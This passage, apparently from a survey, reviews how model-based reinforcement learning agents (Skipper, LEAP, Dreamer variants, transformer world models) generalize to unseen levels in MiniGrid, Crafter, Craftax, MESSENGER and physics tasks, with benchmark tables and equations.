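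All three agents learned the task on new grids from the training generator, with no significant difference between them. On the turned grids, the full agent had the highest success rate at all four lava densities, and it was clearly ahead of the version without the bottleneck. The paper plots these success rates but doesn't tabulate them, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gaps. An ordinary held-out test would have missed the difference because every grid in training was already new.

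A fourth agent used its model only for training. It follows Dyna, a 1991 design that trains value estimates on both real and imagined transitions, then acts without search. Dreamer works similarly but imagines longer sequences. The Dyna agent did badly even on grids like those in training, probably because the model's early predictions were wrong and the value estimates never recovered. To test how much a better model would help, the team had another version generate its transitions from the game's true rules. This version learned the training task well but had no significant advantage over the model-free agent on the turned grids.

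An imperfect model helped with the shift when the agent consulted it on the test grid, but a perfect model that only supplied extra training data did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dyna, because its imagined transitions started from situations the agent had already reached in real play, none of which came from a turned grid. Franceschelli and Musolesi's results on Procgen suggest that imagination helps more when it starts from new situations.

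The value estimates were the weak part of the full agent. During training, the search extends whichever branch has the highest estimated return. On the turned grids, extending branches at random worked significantly better, so the team used random search for those tests. The goal is at least seven cells away at the start, so the agent can't find a complete route in five imagined steps. The search may have helped mainly by showing which moves end in lava. Five steps worked best among the step counts the team tried at a density of 0.35.

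The full agent kept its advantage over the version without a bottleneck in several variations of the task. Zhao and colleagues changed how the agent moves, gave the cells random colours as a distraction, and added a task that required fetching a key before opening a chest. They also varied the grid from 6×6 to 10×10, and the full agent's performance declined more slowly as the grid grew.

These worlds all suit the agent's design unusually well, since each cell is already a separate object and the agent sees the whole grid. A version that encoded the objects as one ordinary vector could learn a single fixed grid but failed when the grid changed every episode, even without any shift between training and test. Using the agent on a Procgen game would first require a reliable way to divide the screen into objects. The model also cannot represent chance events, such as the partly random ghosts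 in Minipacman.

### Skipper: from checkpoint to checkpoint

Five imagined steps cover most of the way across an 8×8 grid, but less than half of the way across a 12×12 one. Zhao, Alver and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built Skipper, an agent that plans over subgoals instead of single moves. They call the subgoals checkpoints. A decision goes like this:

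1. A generator separates the current state into a context, roughly the map, and a short description, roughly the agent's location. It keeps the map and samples 32 new descriptions, which gives 32 imagined states with the agent somewhere else.
2. A clustering step keeps 12 checkpoints that are well spread out. The goal is always one of them.
3. For each pair of checkpoints, Skipper estimates how many steps the trip would take and how much reward it would bring. It deletes connections longer than eight steps.
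4. It plans a route through the remaining connections and selects the next checkpoint.
5. A separate policy chooses single moves towards that checkpoint. After reaching it, or after eight steps, the agent plans again.

The route planning in step 4 is value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every checkpoint $i$:

$$V(i)\leftarrow\max_j\big[\,r_{ij}+\gamma_{ij}V(j)\,\big]$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the expected reward on the way from $i$ to $j$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the discount for the time the trip takes. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a seven-step trip has a discount of $0.99^7$, or 0.93. After five rounds of updates, the agent heads for the checkpoint with the highest result.

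Skipper learns distances from its own past episodes. It takes a state $g$ that it happened to reach and treats that state as if it had been the target all along, a technique called hindsight relabelling. If a move leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, the estimate of the distance $D$ from $s$ to $g$ changes as follows:

$$D(s,g)\leftarrow\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s'=g\\ \infty & \text{if the episode ends at } s'\neq g\\ 1+D(s',g) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

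The distance is the number of steps the current policy would take, which may be more than the shortest path requires. As the policy improves, the estimates fall.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a plan's estimated value is close to its true value if the estimates for single trips are accurate. Leaving out smaller terms, the error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_v\,v_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\epsilon_\gamma\,v_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

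where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $\epsilon_v v_{\max}$ bounds the errors in the estimated rewards and $\epsilon_\gamma$ the errors in the discounts. With $\gamma=0.99$, the second term multiplies $\epsilon_\gamma$ by 10,000. Mistaking an eight-step trip for a nine-step one changes its discount by about 0.009, which is enough to make the bound useless. Real plans pass through only a few checkpoints, so their errors should be far below this worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why Skipper works in practice.

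### How many training grids it takes

Skipper trained for 1.5 million steps on 12×12 grids with a lava density of 0.4. Unlike the earlier agent, it usually trained on a fixed set of 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 grids, though in some runs it got a new grid every episode. The test grids had densities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, and the agent always started on the opposite side from the goal. Every grid has a safe path, so a perfect player would always succeed. Denser lava still leaves less room for mistakes, so comparing agents at the same density is more useful than measuring one agent's decline from 0.25 to 0.55.

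The team tested two versions of Skipper, one that keeps the same checkpoints for a whole episode and one that generates new ones whenever it plans. The second did better on new grids, probably because it can replace a poor set of checkpoints.

With 50 training grids, the model-free agent did well on those grids and badly on new ones, a sign that it had memorized them. Skipper played the training grids less well than its designers expected but was much better than the model-free agent on new ones. The paper again plots the success rates. It does tabulate its significance tests, which cover 20 runs per agent:

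- With one training grid, neither version of Skipper was reliably better than the model-free agent. The generator can't learn to separate the map from the agent's location if the map never changes.
- With 5, 25, 50 or 100 training grids, both versions were better at all four densities. From 25 grids upwards, the difference was so large that, by the paper's own power analysis, two runs of each agent would have been enough to detect it.
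- With a new grid in every episode, the model-free agent caught up. Only the version that regenerates its checkpoints kept a reliable lead, and only at the highest density.

Planning therefore made up for a shortage of training grids here, which longer searches had failed to do for MuZero in Minipacman. With unlimited training grids, planning was mostly unnecessary. In the 2021 experiment, however, the model-free agent fell behind on the test grids even with unlimited training grids. The two experiments used different agents and grid sizes, but a likely reason for the different results is that turning the grid changes it more than adding or removing lava does.

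The comparison also gives Skipper advantages unrelated to planning. The model-free agent shares Skipper's basic architecture but does not learn from hindsight. Skipper's planner always has the goal as a checkpoint, while the model-free agent has to learn from reward that the green square matters. To isolate the effect of planning, Zhao and colleagues tested a version of Skipper that does not plan and always heads straight for the final goal. With 50 training grids, it learned more slowly than the full Skipper but caught up later. Planning over checkpoints evidently speeds up learning, but much of Skipper's final advantage may come from its training method and its attention mechanism, which is like the earlier agent's. Without that mechanism, Skipper did significantly worse on new grids.

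LEAP, one of two other planners tested, looks for a short chain of subgoals that leads to the goal. The original version did so poorly on these grids that the team gave it Skipper's generator and distance estimates. The modified version did better than the model-free agent on new grids but worse than Skipper.

The other planner, Director, comes from Hafner's group and is closely related to Dreamer. One part sets subgoals, another pursues them, and both train in imagination. Director did well on a single grid but deteriorated quickly as the number of training grids grew, and it did poorly on new grids however many it had trained on. Part of the problem was that Director needs long episodes to learn its world model, and lava keeps episodes short. Replacing the lava with walls improved its results on the training grids, but it still generalized badly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its world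 model was not accurate enough on new grids. This is one of the few held-out tests of a Dreamer-like agent, but it is weak evidence about DreamerV3, because the designers of a competing method ran it and the task was unlike those Director was built for.

### Subgoals that cannot exist

Skipper's generator can produce states that put the agent in places it has never visited. This is useful on a new grid, but some of the generated states are impossible, such as one with the agent in a cell that no safe path reaches. In one run, the distance estimator placed an impossible state of this kind very close to every other state. The planner used it as a shortcut and estimated that the agent could reach the goal in 2.2 steps, when it needed at least 17.

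A planner that compares routes tends to choose ones that contain such errors. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point, a true 17-step route is worth at most $0.99^{17}$, or 0.84, while the imaginary shortcut appears to be worth 0.98. Skipper's limit of eight steps per connection doesn't remove the shortcut, because the shortcut's connections look short. Hindsight training can't correct the mistake either. It uses only states that the agent has reached, so the distance to an impossible state is always a guess.

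Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied this failure systematically and distinguished two kinds of "hallucinated" subgoal. A permanently infeasible one is not part of the game at all, or is a state that no policy can reach from anywhere. The agent surrounded by lava is an example, and so is a grid with no agent in it. A temporarily infeasible subgoal is a real state that the agent can't reach from where it is now. More precisely, if $D_\pi(s,g)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $s$ to $g$, the subgoal is feasible within $\tau$ steps when

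$$P\big(D_\pi(s,g)\le\tau\big)>0$$

To produce both kinds, the team built a MiniGrid game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster. The agent cannot drop either item, so once it has the sword, it cannot reach any state without the sword for the rest of the episode, even one that was a sensible subgoal a moment earlier.

In this game, about 3 percent of the subgoals that Skipper's generator proposed were permanently infeasible and about 5 percent were temporarily infeasible. Skipper considers 24 checkpoints at a time here, twice its usual number, so an average set contains about two impossible ones. One is enough to spoil a plan if its estimated distance is badly wrong. LEAP is more vulnerable because it depends on a single chain of subgoals. If 8 percent of subgoals were impossible and LEAP chose three at random, 22 percent of its chains would contain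 at least one impossible subgoal. LEAP's search for the shortest chain increases the risk because it favours subgoals whose estimated distance is too low.

Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), brings the three projects together and describes this as a common failure and a safety risk in planning agents, most of which do not check the states their models generate. An agent pursuing an impossible subgoal resembles one with a wrong goal, although its plan still ends at the rewarded goal.

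### Learning which subgoals to reject

As a first remedy, Zhao and colleagues made a small change to Skipper's training. They also trained the distance estimator on subgoals from the generator, including impossible ones. No move reaches an impossible state, so the first line of the update rule never applies. Each update sets the estimate to one more than the estimate for the next state, and the distance grows until the planner no longer rates the subgoal highly. During training, Skipper almost stopped choosing impossible subgoals. LEAP also did significantly better on new grids with this change.

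The 2024 paper turns the idea into a separate network, a feasibility evaluator, that can work with an existing planner without changing it. For a given subgoal, the evaluator predicts a probability for each number of steps the agent might take to reach it, from 1 to 15, and one for anything longer. The planner can then reject subgoals that the agent will probably not reach in time.

The evaluator needs training examples of every kind of subgoal. Half of its training pairs combine two states from the same episode, from which it learns short distances. A quarter use subgoals from the generator, which cover the permanently infeasible ones. The last quarter combine states from different episodes on the same grid. For example, suppose the agent took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. From a pair that combines a state with only the sword and a state with only the shield,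 the evaluator learns that the agent can't get from one to the other, which neither episode could have shown by itself.

Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to Skipper and LEAP, trained them on 50 grids and tested them on new ones with lava densities from 0.25 to 0.55. They ran each experiment 20 times, in both the sword-and-shield game and the simpler lava task. With the evaluator, both planners pursued fewer impossible subgoals and succeeded more often on new grids in both tasks. The paper shows the size of these gains only in plots. LEAP improved much more in the lava task than in the sword-and-shield game, where it failed so often on 12×12 grids that the team tested it on 8×8 ones instead. Skipper already did well in the lava task without the evaluator.

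Part of the improvement may not come from rejecting subgoals. In the sword-and-shield game, LEAP did best when the evaluator's training mixture left out pairs from different episodes, even though those pairs target the game's main difficulty. Zhao and colleagues think this mixture worked best because it also improved the distance estimates for subgoals that the agent can reach. Skipper did best in the same game with the opposite mixture, which included pairs from different episodes but no generated subgoals. The standard mixture is a compromise for designers who don't know in advance which kind of impossible subgoal will cause trouble.

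The evaluator also helped a Dyna agent, which imagines single transitions and has no subgoals. The agent did not learn from a transition if the evaluator gave the imagined next state less than a 5 percent chance of following from the current one. The agent's value estimates became more accurate and its scores rose significantly, but the scores are from the 50 training grids, so they don't show better generalization.

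MuZero and Dreamer also rely on predicted states without checking whether the agent could reach them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that MuZero could discard impossible states during its search, but they did not test this. They built the evaluator into DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, so that imagined states the agent could not reach would no longer affect the returns it learns from. DreamerV2 has no simple way to tell whether two of its internal states are the same, so the team compared them statistically, along with their predicted rewards and values. They did not have enough computing power to produce results. The evidence that rejecting impossible states helps on new levels therefore still comes from one research group's work with Skipper and LEAP on small, fully visible grids.

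## Crafter and Craftax: new worlds every episode, and worlds with changed contents

The MiniGrid agents could see their whole grid and had only one or two things to do in it. Crafter is a much broader test. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced it as a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. The world has 64×64 cells, but the player sees only a nine-by-seven area around it, with its inventory displayed below. The player has to eat, drink, sleep, survive zombies at night and gather materials for tools, which make further tools possible. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and the player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine it.

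The game has 22 achievements, such as drinking water, placing a table or defeating a skeleton. An agent earns a point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It loses a tenth of a point for each health point lost and gains a tenth for each one recovered. The episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps, and the next one starts in a newly generated world with different lakes, forests and caves.

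### One score for 22 skills

Each achievement has a success rate $s_i$, the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once. The Crafter score combines the 22 rates:

$$S=\exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero doesn't reduce the score to zero. If the game had only two achievements, success rates of 50 and 50 would give $\sqrt{51\times 51}-1$, which is 50. Rates of 100 and 0 would give $\sqrt{101\times 1}-1$, or about 9, although the ordinary average is 50 in both cases. The score is therefore higher for an agent that can do many things some of the time than for one that does half of them perfectly and never manages the rest. Raising the success rate for collecting a diamond from 0 to 1 percent adds about 13 times as much to the sum of logarithms as raising the rate for collecting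 wood from 90 to 95 percent.

Many papers also report the reward as a percentage of the maximum of 22. Apart from the small health component, this percentage is the ordinary average of the success rates, so it depends less on rare achievements, and the two measures can rank agents differently.

### New maps from the same generator

The standard Crafter benchmark gives an agent one million steps. Every episode has a new map, so the agent can't do well by memorizing a route, and a high score is evidence that its skills work in worlds it has not seen. But all the worlds come from one generator, which produces the same kinds of terrain, creatures and materials each time. The benchmark therefore tests a broad range of skills on new maps, without testing how the agent handles new kinds of worlds. Like Dreamer's Procgen runs, it also has no fixed set of training worlds, so it can't measure a generalization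 gap, which is the difference between an agent's scores on training worlds and on unseen ones.

The score depends heavily on how fast an agent learns, because the success rates cover every training episode. An agent that never finds coal in the first half of its episodes but always finds it in the second half gets a success rate of 50 percent, even though it has mastered the skill. Early training may also count for more than its share of the steps, because an agent that dies quickly completes more episodes in the same number of steps.

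The human score of 50.5 on Crafter comes from five people who read the instructions, practised for up to several hours and then recorded 100 episodes between them. The game was hard even for them. They found a diamond in 12 percent of episodes and unlocked all 22 achievements in only five of the 100.

### How model-free agents caught up with Dreamer

The table shows published scores after one million steps. The reward column gives the total reward per episode, where the source reports it.

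| Player | World model? | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| Curious Replay | Yes | 19.4 | – |
| PPO, residual network | No | 15.6 | 10.3 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| PPO, tuned, large network with memory | No | 12.1 | – |
| PPO, tuned | No | 10.3 | – |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO, original settings | No | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | No | 4.3 | 5.0 |
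| Random actions | No | 1.6 | 2.1 |

In Hafner's original comparison, DreamerV2 scored more than twice as high as either PPO or Rainbow, a Q-learning agent that combines several earlier improvements. DreamerV2 collected stone in 43 percent of episodes, compared with 3 percent for PPO and 0.2 percent for Rainbow. None of the three learned to collect iron.

That lead over PPO depended on PPO's settings, which Hafner had taken from Atari. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) kept the same network and tuned the settings for Crafter. This raised PPO's score from 4.6 to 10.3, level with DreamerV2. A much larger network with a memory reached 12.1. The team also tuned DreamerV2 but could not improve on its published score.

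The lead then changed several times. On the benchmark's own scoreboard, as copied by Ecosyste.ms in late 2024, DreamerV3 scores 14.5 and a PPO agent with a deeper, residual image network scores 15.6. These scores are too close to show which agent is better, and DreamerV3 earned more reward. The top entry is Curious Replay, a version of DreamerV3 that chooses which past experiences its world model trains on. Another model-free method scored 21.8, but the scoreboard lists it separately because it uses knowledge of how the achievements are structured.

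An agent in Crafter may need less foresight than the chain of tools suggests. Stanić and colleagues found that a PPO agent with no memory unlocked 19 of the 22 achievements at least occasionally within a million steps. They suspected the inventory display served as a scratchpad, since an agent that sees a stone pickaxe there can learn to look for iron without remembering or planning. When they removed the display, the score of the smaller memoryless agent fell from 10.3 to 6.9, and a similar agent with memory scored 7.7.

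### Craftax: the same policy with and without a world model

Craftax-Classic is a fast near-replica of Crafter. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used it for one of the clearest comparisons of agents with and without a world model. They first improved a PPO agent with a larger network and a small memory, then added a world model, so the two versions share the same policy design.

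The world model divides each screen into 81 tiles and represents each tile by its number in a growing dictionary of tiles. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, predicts the tiles of the next screen from the earlier screens and actions. For the first 200,000 steps, the policy learns only from real play while the model improves, and after that the policy also trains on 20-step sequences generated by the model. Like Dreamer, the agent does not search before it acts.

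The table gives results after one million steps, with the reward as a percentage of its maximum.

| Player | World model? | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with copied tiles (2026) | Yes | 72.5% | 35.6 |
| Dedieu and colleagues' best agent | Yes | 67.4% | 27.9 |
| Human experts | – | 65.0% | 50.5 |
| Dedieu and colleagues' PPO agent | No | 55.5% | 16.8 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 53.2% | 14.5 |
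| Dedieu and colleagues' first world-model agent | Yes | 31.9% | 5.0 |

The human and DreamerV3 figures come from the original Crafter. When Dedieu and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on Craftax-Classic themselves, it earned 47.2 percent.

Their best agent earned 12 percentage points more reward than the PPO agent after the same amount of play in the real game. It was the first agent to exceed the human experts' reward, although its score was little more than half of theirs. The experts sometimes managed difficult achievements that agents rarely reach, and the agent's score includes its early training.

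The first version of the world-model agent, however, did much worse than PPO. It learned its own encoding of the whole screen and trained its policy only on imagined play. Removing real play from the best agent's policy training reduced its reward to 55.0 percent, about the same as PPO's. Starting imagined training from the start, before the model had learned anything useful, reduced the reward to 33.5 percent.

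The advantage also depended on the agent's 7×7-pixel patches, which exactly match the square tiles that make up Crafter's world. With 5×5 patches the agent earned 57.3 percent, barely more than PPO, and with 9×9 patches it earned 45.6 percent, less than PPO. The same method might not beat a good model-free agent in a game without a regular grid. It also needs far more computation. The paper lists a training time of 759 minutes for the best agent and 15 minutes for PPO.

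The 2026 result at the top of the table comes from Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*. In long imagined sequences, models of this kind tend to duplicate objects, lose them or turn them into something else. A cow might vanish between two steps because the model predicts every tile afresh. Kim and colleagues kept the transformer and its training loss but changed how the agent builds the next screen. Each tile is now either a copy of a nearby tile from the previous screen or a newly generated one. The program assigns copied and new tiles to the whole screen together, and it can't use the same old tile twice. Each copy receives the value

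$$A_{ij}=p_j(u_i)-c\,D(i,j)$$

where $p_j(u_i)$ is the probability the transformer gives to finding old tile $u_i$ at position $j$, $D$ penalizes tiles that would have to move too far, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. A newly generated tile receives the transformer's highest probability for that position, minus a fixed penalty. The program looks for the assignment with the highest total value.

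Kim and colleagues reran Dedieu and colleagues' agent with matching settings, and it earned 68.6 percent reward and a score of 27.2. Copying tiles raised the reward to 72.5 percent and the score to 35.6. The two agents otherwise used the same world model, so better imagined play evidently led to better real play in new worlds.

The full version of Craftax has more levels and achievements and is much harder. After one million steps, Dedieu and colleagues' world-model agent earned 5.4 percent of the maximum reward, and their PPO agent earned 4.6 percent. This lead is small, and both agents had barely begun to learn the game.

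*M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger advantage over model-free agents on full Craftax. Its agent, which later work calls Simulus, trains its policy entirely in imagination. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching situations where four predictors disagree about what will happen next, which directs it towards parts of the world that its model hasn't yet learned. With one million steps, it clearly beat two model-free methods designed for exploration and PPO with a memory. Cohen and colleagues trained it five times and tested each run on 100 episodes afterwards, so the result measures final skill and excludes the early failures that lower a Crafter score.

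Simulus also scored higher than Dedieu and colleagues' agent, but it received the map and inventory as symbols, while the other agent had to read them from an image. The team tested the exploration bonus separately only on Atari games and tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. The bonus was crucial there, but its contribution to the Craftax result is unclear.

### Learning faster or generalizing better

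Agents with a good world model now lead at one million steps, and much of their lead comes from learning faster. Kim and colleagues' agent earned 63.1 percent reward after 500,000 steps, more than Dedieu and colleagues' PPO agent earned after a million. The benefit of copying tiles also shrank, from 8.8 percentage points of reward at 500,000 steps to 3.9 at a million. The difference in score did not shrink, though, so the agent with copied tiles still did better on rarer achievements.

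Model-free agents continue to improve when they get more steps. Stanić and colleagues trained their larger PPO network, without a memory, for 20 million steps on Crafter:

| Steps | 1 million | 2 million | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter score | 11.6 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 27.8 | 30.5 |

By five million steps, the model-free agent had unlocked every achievement except the diamond, though not regularly. The later episodes also all took place in new worlds, so its lower score at one million steps came from too little training, not from a failure of model-free skills to transfer to new maps. The best world-model agent still did better with a twentieth of the experience, scoring 35.6 in the near-replica.

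A fair comparison gives every agent the same number of steps, but that number varies between papers. *From Observations to Events* (2026), which modifies DreamerV3 and Simulus, keeps the limit of one million steps on Craftax, while *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares agents on Crafter after 10 million frames.

A world model might also help an agent generalize better from the same set of training worlds, but these experiments can't distinguish this from faster learning. A suitable test would be easy to set up because Crafter derives all its randomness from a seed and the episode number. An experimenter could train agents on 200 fixed worlds until their training scores matched, then compare them on new worlds. This would be the Crafter equivalent of the 500-level test of MuZero on Procgen.

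### New colours for familiar objects

Stanić and colleagues changed the contents of the worlds as well as the maps. They compared six agents, all trained with PPO for one million steps and none with a world model. Four used ordinary image networks, either small or large and with or without a memory. The other two, called "object-centric" agents, divide the processed image into patches and use attention to select the relevant ones, much as Zhao and colleagues' MiniGrid agent selects a few relevant cells.

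In the first set of tests, trees, cows, zombies, stones, coal and skeletons each came in four colour variants. The test worlds always contained the second, third and fourth variants in equal numbers. The training worlds ranged from an equal mixture of all four variants to the first variant alone.

Agents scored about the same in testing as in training when each test variant made up 16 percent of the objects in training. At 4 percent, test scores fell by 1 to 2 points. When training included only the first variant, the agents kept between 54 and 72 percent of their training scores, and the two agents with a memory lost the most.

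Some agents did much better in the test after a little exposure to the new variants during training. When each new variant made up 1 percent of the training objects, the better object-centric agent's score rose from 8.0 to 9.3, and the score of the small network with a memory rose from 5.8 to 8.2. The two ordinary networks without a memory did not improve.

The hardest version of this test is arguably unfair. An agent that has only seen one colour of tree cannot know that an object in another colour gives wood until it tries. A person would probably experiment and learn from the result, but the agents could not, because their learning had stopped. Many achievements remain possible with the objects that did not change, such as water, which may explain why scores did not fall further.

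### Fewer trees and more zombies

The second set of tests kept the colours and changed how many objects each world contains. An ordinary Crafter world has about 189 trees, 26 cows and 15 zombies. The easiest worlds have 764 trees, 100 cows and 3 zombies, and the hardest have 52 trees, 6 cows and 60 zombies. All 22 achievements are still possible in the hardest worlds.

The table shows the scores for this change and for the hardest colour test.

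| PPO agent | Colours: training | Colours: test | Numbers: training | Numbers: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 10.5 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Large network | 11.8 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| Small network with memory | 10.7 | 5.8 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Large network with memory | 11.9 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 3.4 |
| Object-centric, self-attention | 11.1 | 8.0 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| Object-centric, cross-attention | 10.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 4.2 |

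In the hardest worlds, the agents kept only 19 to 28 percent of their training scores. The object-centric agent with self-attention had the highest test score in seven of the eight combinations of training and test worlds. It usually had the highest training score as well, so part of its advantage was that it had learned more in training.

Part of each drop occurs because the test worlds are harder, and the milder tests allow a rough estimate of this part. After training in the easiest worlds, the small network without a memory scored 13.1 there and 8.8 in ordinary worlds, a drop of 4.3 points. The same kind of agent scores 10.3 in ordinary worlds when it trains in them. So about 2.8 points of the drop came from the ordinary worlds being harder, and about 1.5 from not having trained in them.

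The object-centric agent with self-attention scored 12.8 in ordinary worlds after training in the easiest ones, while agents of the same design that trained in ordinary worlds scored only 11.1. Its drop from 18.6 in the easiest worlds is therefore not enough to show poor generalization. Perhaps the easy worlds let it practise later steps in the chain of tools that it would otherwise rarely have reached.

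In the opposite test, this agent trained in ordinary worlds and then moved to the easiest ones, where its score rose from 11.5 to 12.9. An agent trained in the easiest worlds scored about 18 there, so although the first agent's score rose, it made little use of the extra resources.

No agent trained in the hardest worlds, so we can't tell how much of the drop to scores of 3.0 to 4.9 was unavoidable. The scores also don't show how the agents failed.

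The paper includes DreamerV2 results only for the ordinary game, so these tests don't show whether a world model would have helped. It might help more with changed numbers than with changed colours. A zombie behaves the same way whether there are 3 or 60, so a model that has learned this behaviour could still make useful predictions. A new colour could cause errors when the encoder turns the screen into a compact state, and every prediction would then start from a wrong state. Even with changed numbers, an agent trained in imagination would act on a policy learned mostly in safe worlds, unless its imagined play included many more enemies than it had met. Stanić and colleagues suggest combining object-centric networks with a world model, and their test worlds would be a suitable place to try this.

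## Dreamer-based agents in unseen games, obstacle courses and altered scenes

The agents tested on changed objects in Crafter had no world model. Four recent experiments tested agents built on DreamerV3 under conditions that differed from training. They changed the roles of characters in a game, the strength of gravity, the number of obstacles in a drone's path, or the colours, lighting and camera position of a scene. Only the experiments that changed roles or scenes also tested model-free agents under the new conditions.

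### New roles for familiar characters

MESSENGER is a game on a 10×10 grid in which the agent must fetch a message from one character and take it to another while avoiding an enemy. The agent earns half a point for getting the message and one point for delivering it, for a maximum of 1.5. If it touches the enemy, or reaches the recipient without the message, it loses a point and the game ends. Characters such as a ferry, a dog or a researcher swap roles from one game to the next. A short manual describes them, with statements such as that the plane flying away from the agent carries the message. Two games can look identical but have different manuals, so an agent that ignores the text can only guess the roles.

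Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, built LED-WM, a version of DreamerV3 whose encoder links each sentence of the manual to a character on the grid. A fixed language model turns every sentence into a vector. For each character, the encoder combines the character's symbol with a record of its movements. The entry for character $i$ at time $t$ is

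$$D_i^t=\frac{p_i^t-p_a^t}{\lVert p_i^t-p_a^t\rVert}\cdot\frac{p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}}{\lVert p_i^t-p_i^{t-1}\rVert}$$

where $p_i$ is the character's position and $p_a$ is the agent's. The result is 1 if the character moves directly away from the agent and −1 if it heads straight for it. An attention step compares this information with the sentences and puts a weighted mixture of them, ideally dominated by the right one, into the character's cell. The rest of the world model then works with this annotated grid.

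Nguyen and Lee also removed Dreamer's decoder because they found that reconstruction harmed generalization. Instead, they trained the model to predict, several steps ahead, the rewards and whether the game continues. Reconstruction had helped MuZero on new Procgen levels. The difference may come from the input, since a grid of symbols has no small visual details for an encoder to miss.

MESSENGER has four tests:

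- **Still characters.** Nobody but the agent moves. The test games bring together characters that never met in training, give some of them new roles and use new wording.
- **Familiar movements.** Every game, in training and in the test, has one character that chases the agent, one that flees and one that stays put.
- **New movements.** The training games are of the same kind, but a test game may have, say, three chasers.
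- **Look-alikes.** There are five characters, some of which look the same and differ only in how they move.

The table compares the win rates, in percent, of LED-WM and two model-free agents, EMMA and CRL. EMMA also uses attention to match sentences with characters, but passes the result directly to its policy. CRL adds a constraint that discourages the agent from associating a character with the role it usually had in training. The figures for EMMA and CRL come from earlier papers.

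| Agent | World model? | Still characters | Familiar movements | New movements | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED-WM | Yes | 100 | 97 | 52 | 35 |
| CRL | No | 88 | – | 76 | 32 |
| EMMA | No | 85 | – | 45 | 10 |
| EMMA with curriculum | No | 88 | – | 95 | 22 |

LED-WM lost about 45 percentage points when the test games had new combinations of movements. EMMA won 95 percent of those games after training first on easier stages, so their difficulty can't explain most of the drop. Without that curriculum, EMMA won only 45 percent, so training on easier stages first made a much larger difference than any world model did. Nobody has tried the curriculum on LED-WM.

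The closest model-free counterpart to LED-WM is EMMA without a curriculum. LED-WM beat it by 15 points with still characters and 25 with look-alikes. With new movements it led by 7 points, which is less than the spread between EMMA's training runs. Some of the advantage with look-alikes probably comes from the movement records rather than from training in imagination, because movement distinguishes those characters.

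Nguyen and Lee also used published code to retrain Dynalang, an earlier world-model agent from a group that included Hafner. It won at most 4 percent of the games in any test. They suspect it failed because it has no explicit way to link a sentence to a character. A world model that learns from text is therefore not enough by itself to handle new games.

CRL does better than LED-WM with new movements. Nguyen and Lee think this may be because LED-WM learned habits, such as treating the dog as the goal, that CRL's constraint is meant to prevent. Win rates can't confirm this, because an agent loses the game whether it delivers to the wrong character or fails to outrun the enemy.

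A related benchmark, MESSENGER-WM, includes several combinations of movements in training. In its hardest test, the characters have never appeared together and each has a new role, a new way of moving or both. LED-WM averaged 1.16 points out of 1.5 on this test, not far below its 1.31 when only the grouping of characters was new. The best version of EMMA-LWM, another world-model agent, scored 0.62 on the hardest test, although it had learned from expert demonstrations. The comparison has no model-free agent, but it suggests that LED-WM can recombine what it has learned when its training games are varied enough.

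An agent can also use its world model to prepare for an unfamiliar game before playing it. Nguyen and Lee gave LED-WM the manual and first screen of a test game, let it imagine 60 playthroughs, and trained the policy further on imagined play if the expected score was low. The average score rose very slightly, from −0.11 to −0.01 with look-alikes and from 1.448 to 1.451 with familiar movements. They report no result for new movements, where LED-WM had lost the most and preparation would have been most useful.

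### Gravity outside the training range

In MESSENGER, the agent can read about the rules of a new game. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to discover what has changed for themselves. The agents swing a ball into a cup or make a simulated two-legged body walk. Gravity varies between episodes in both tasks, along with the length of the string in the ball task and the strength of the joints in the walking task. These parameters make up the context.

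In training, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s², or half to one and a half times its normal value. The shifted tests used values from 0.98 to 4.9 and from 14.7 to 19.6. String length ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 in training, and the tests used lengths from 0.03 to 0.15 and from 0.45 to 0.6.

Plain DreamerV3 can only pick up the context indirectly, through its memory of the episode so far. The new agent, DALI, has a separate network that reads a short stretch of recent observations and actions and summarizes the context as a vector $e_t$. A second network uses this vector to predict the next observation, and both networks train to minimize

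$$L=\lVert o_{t+1}-f(o_t,a_t,e_t)\rVert^2$$

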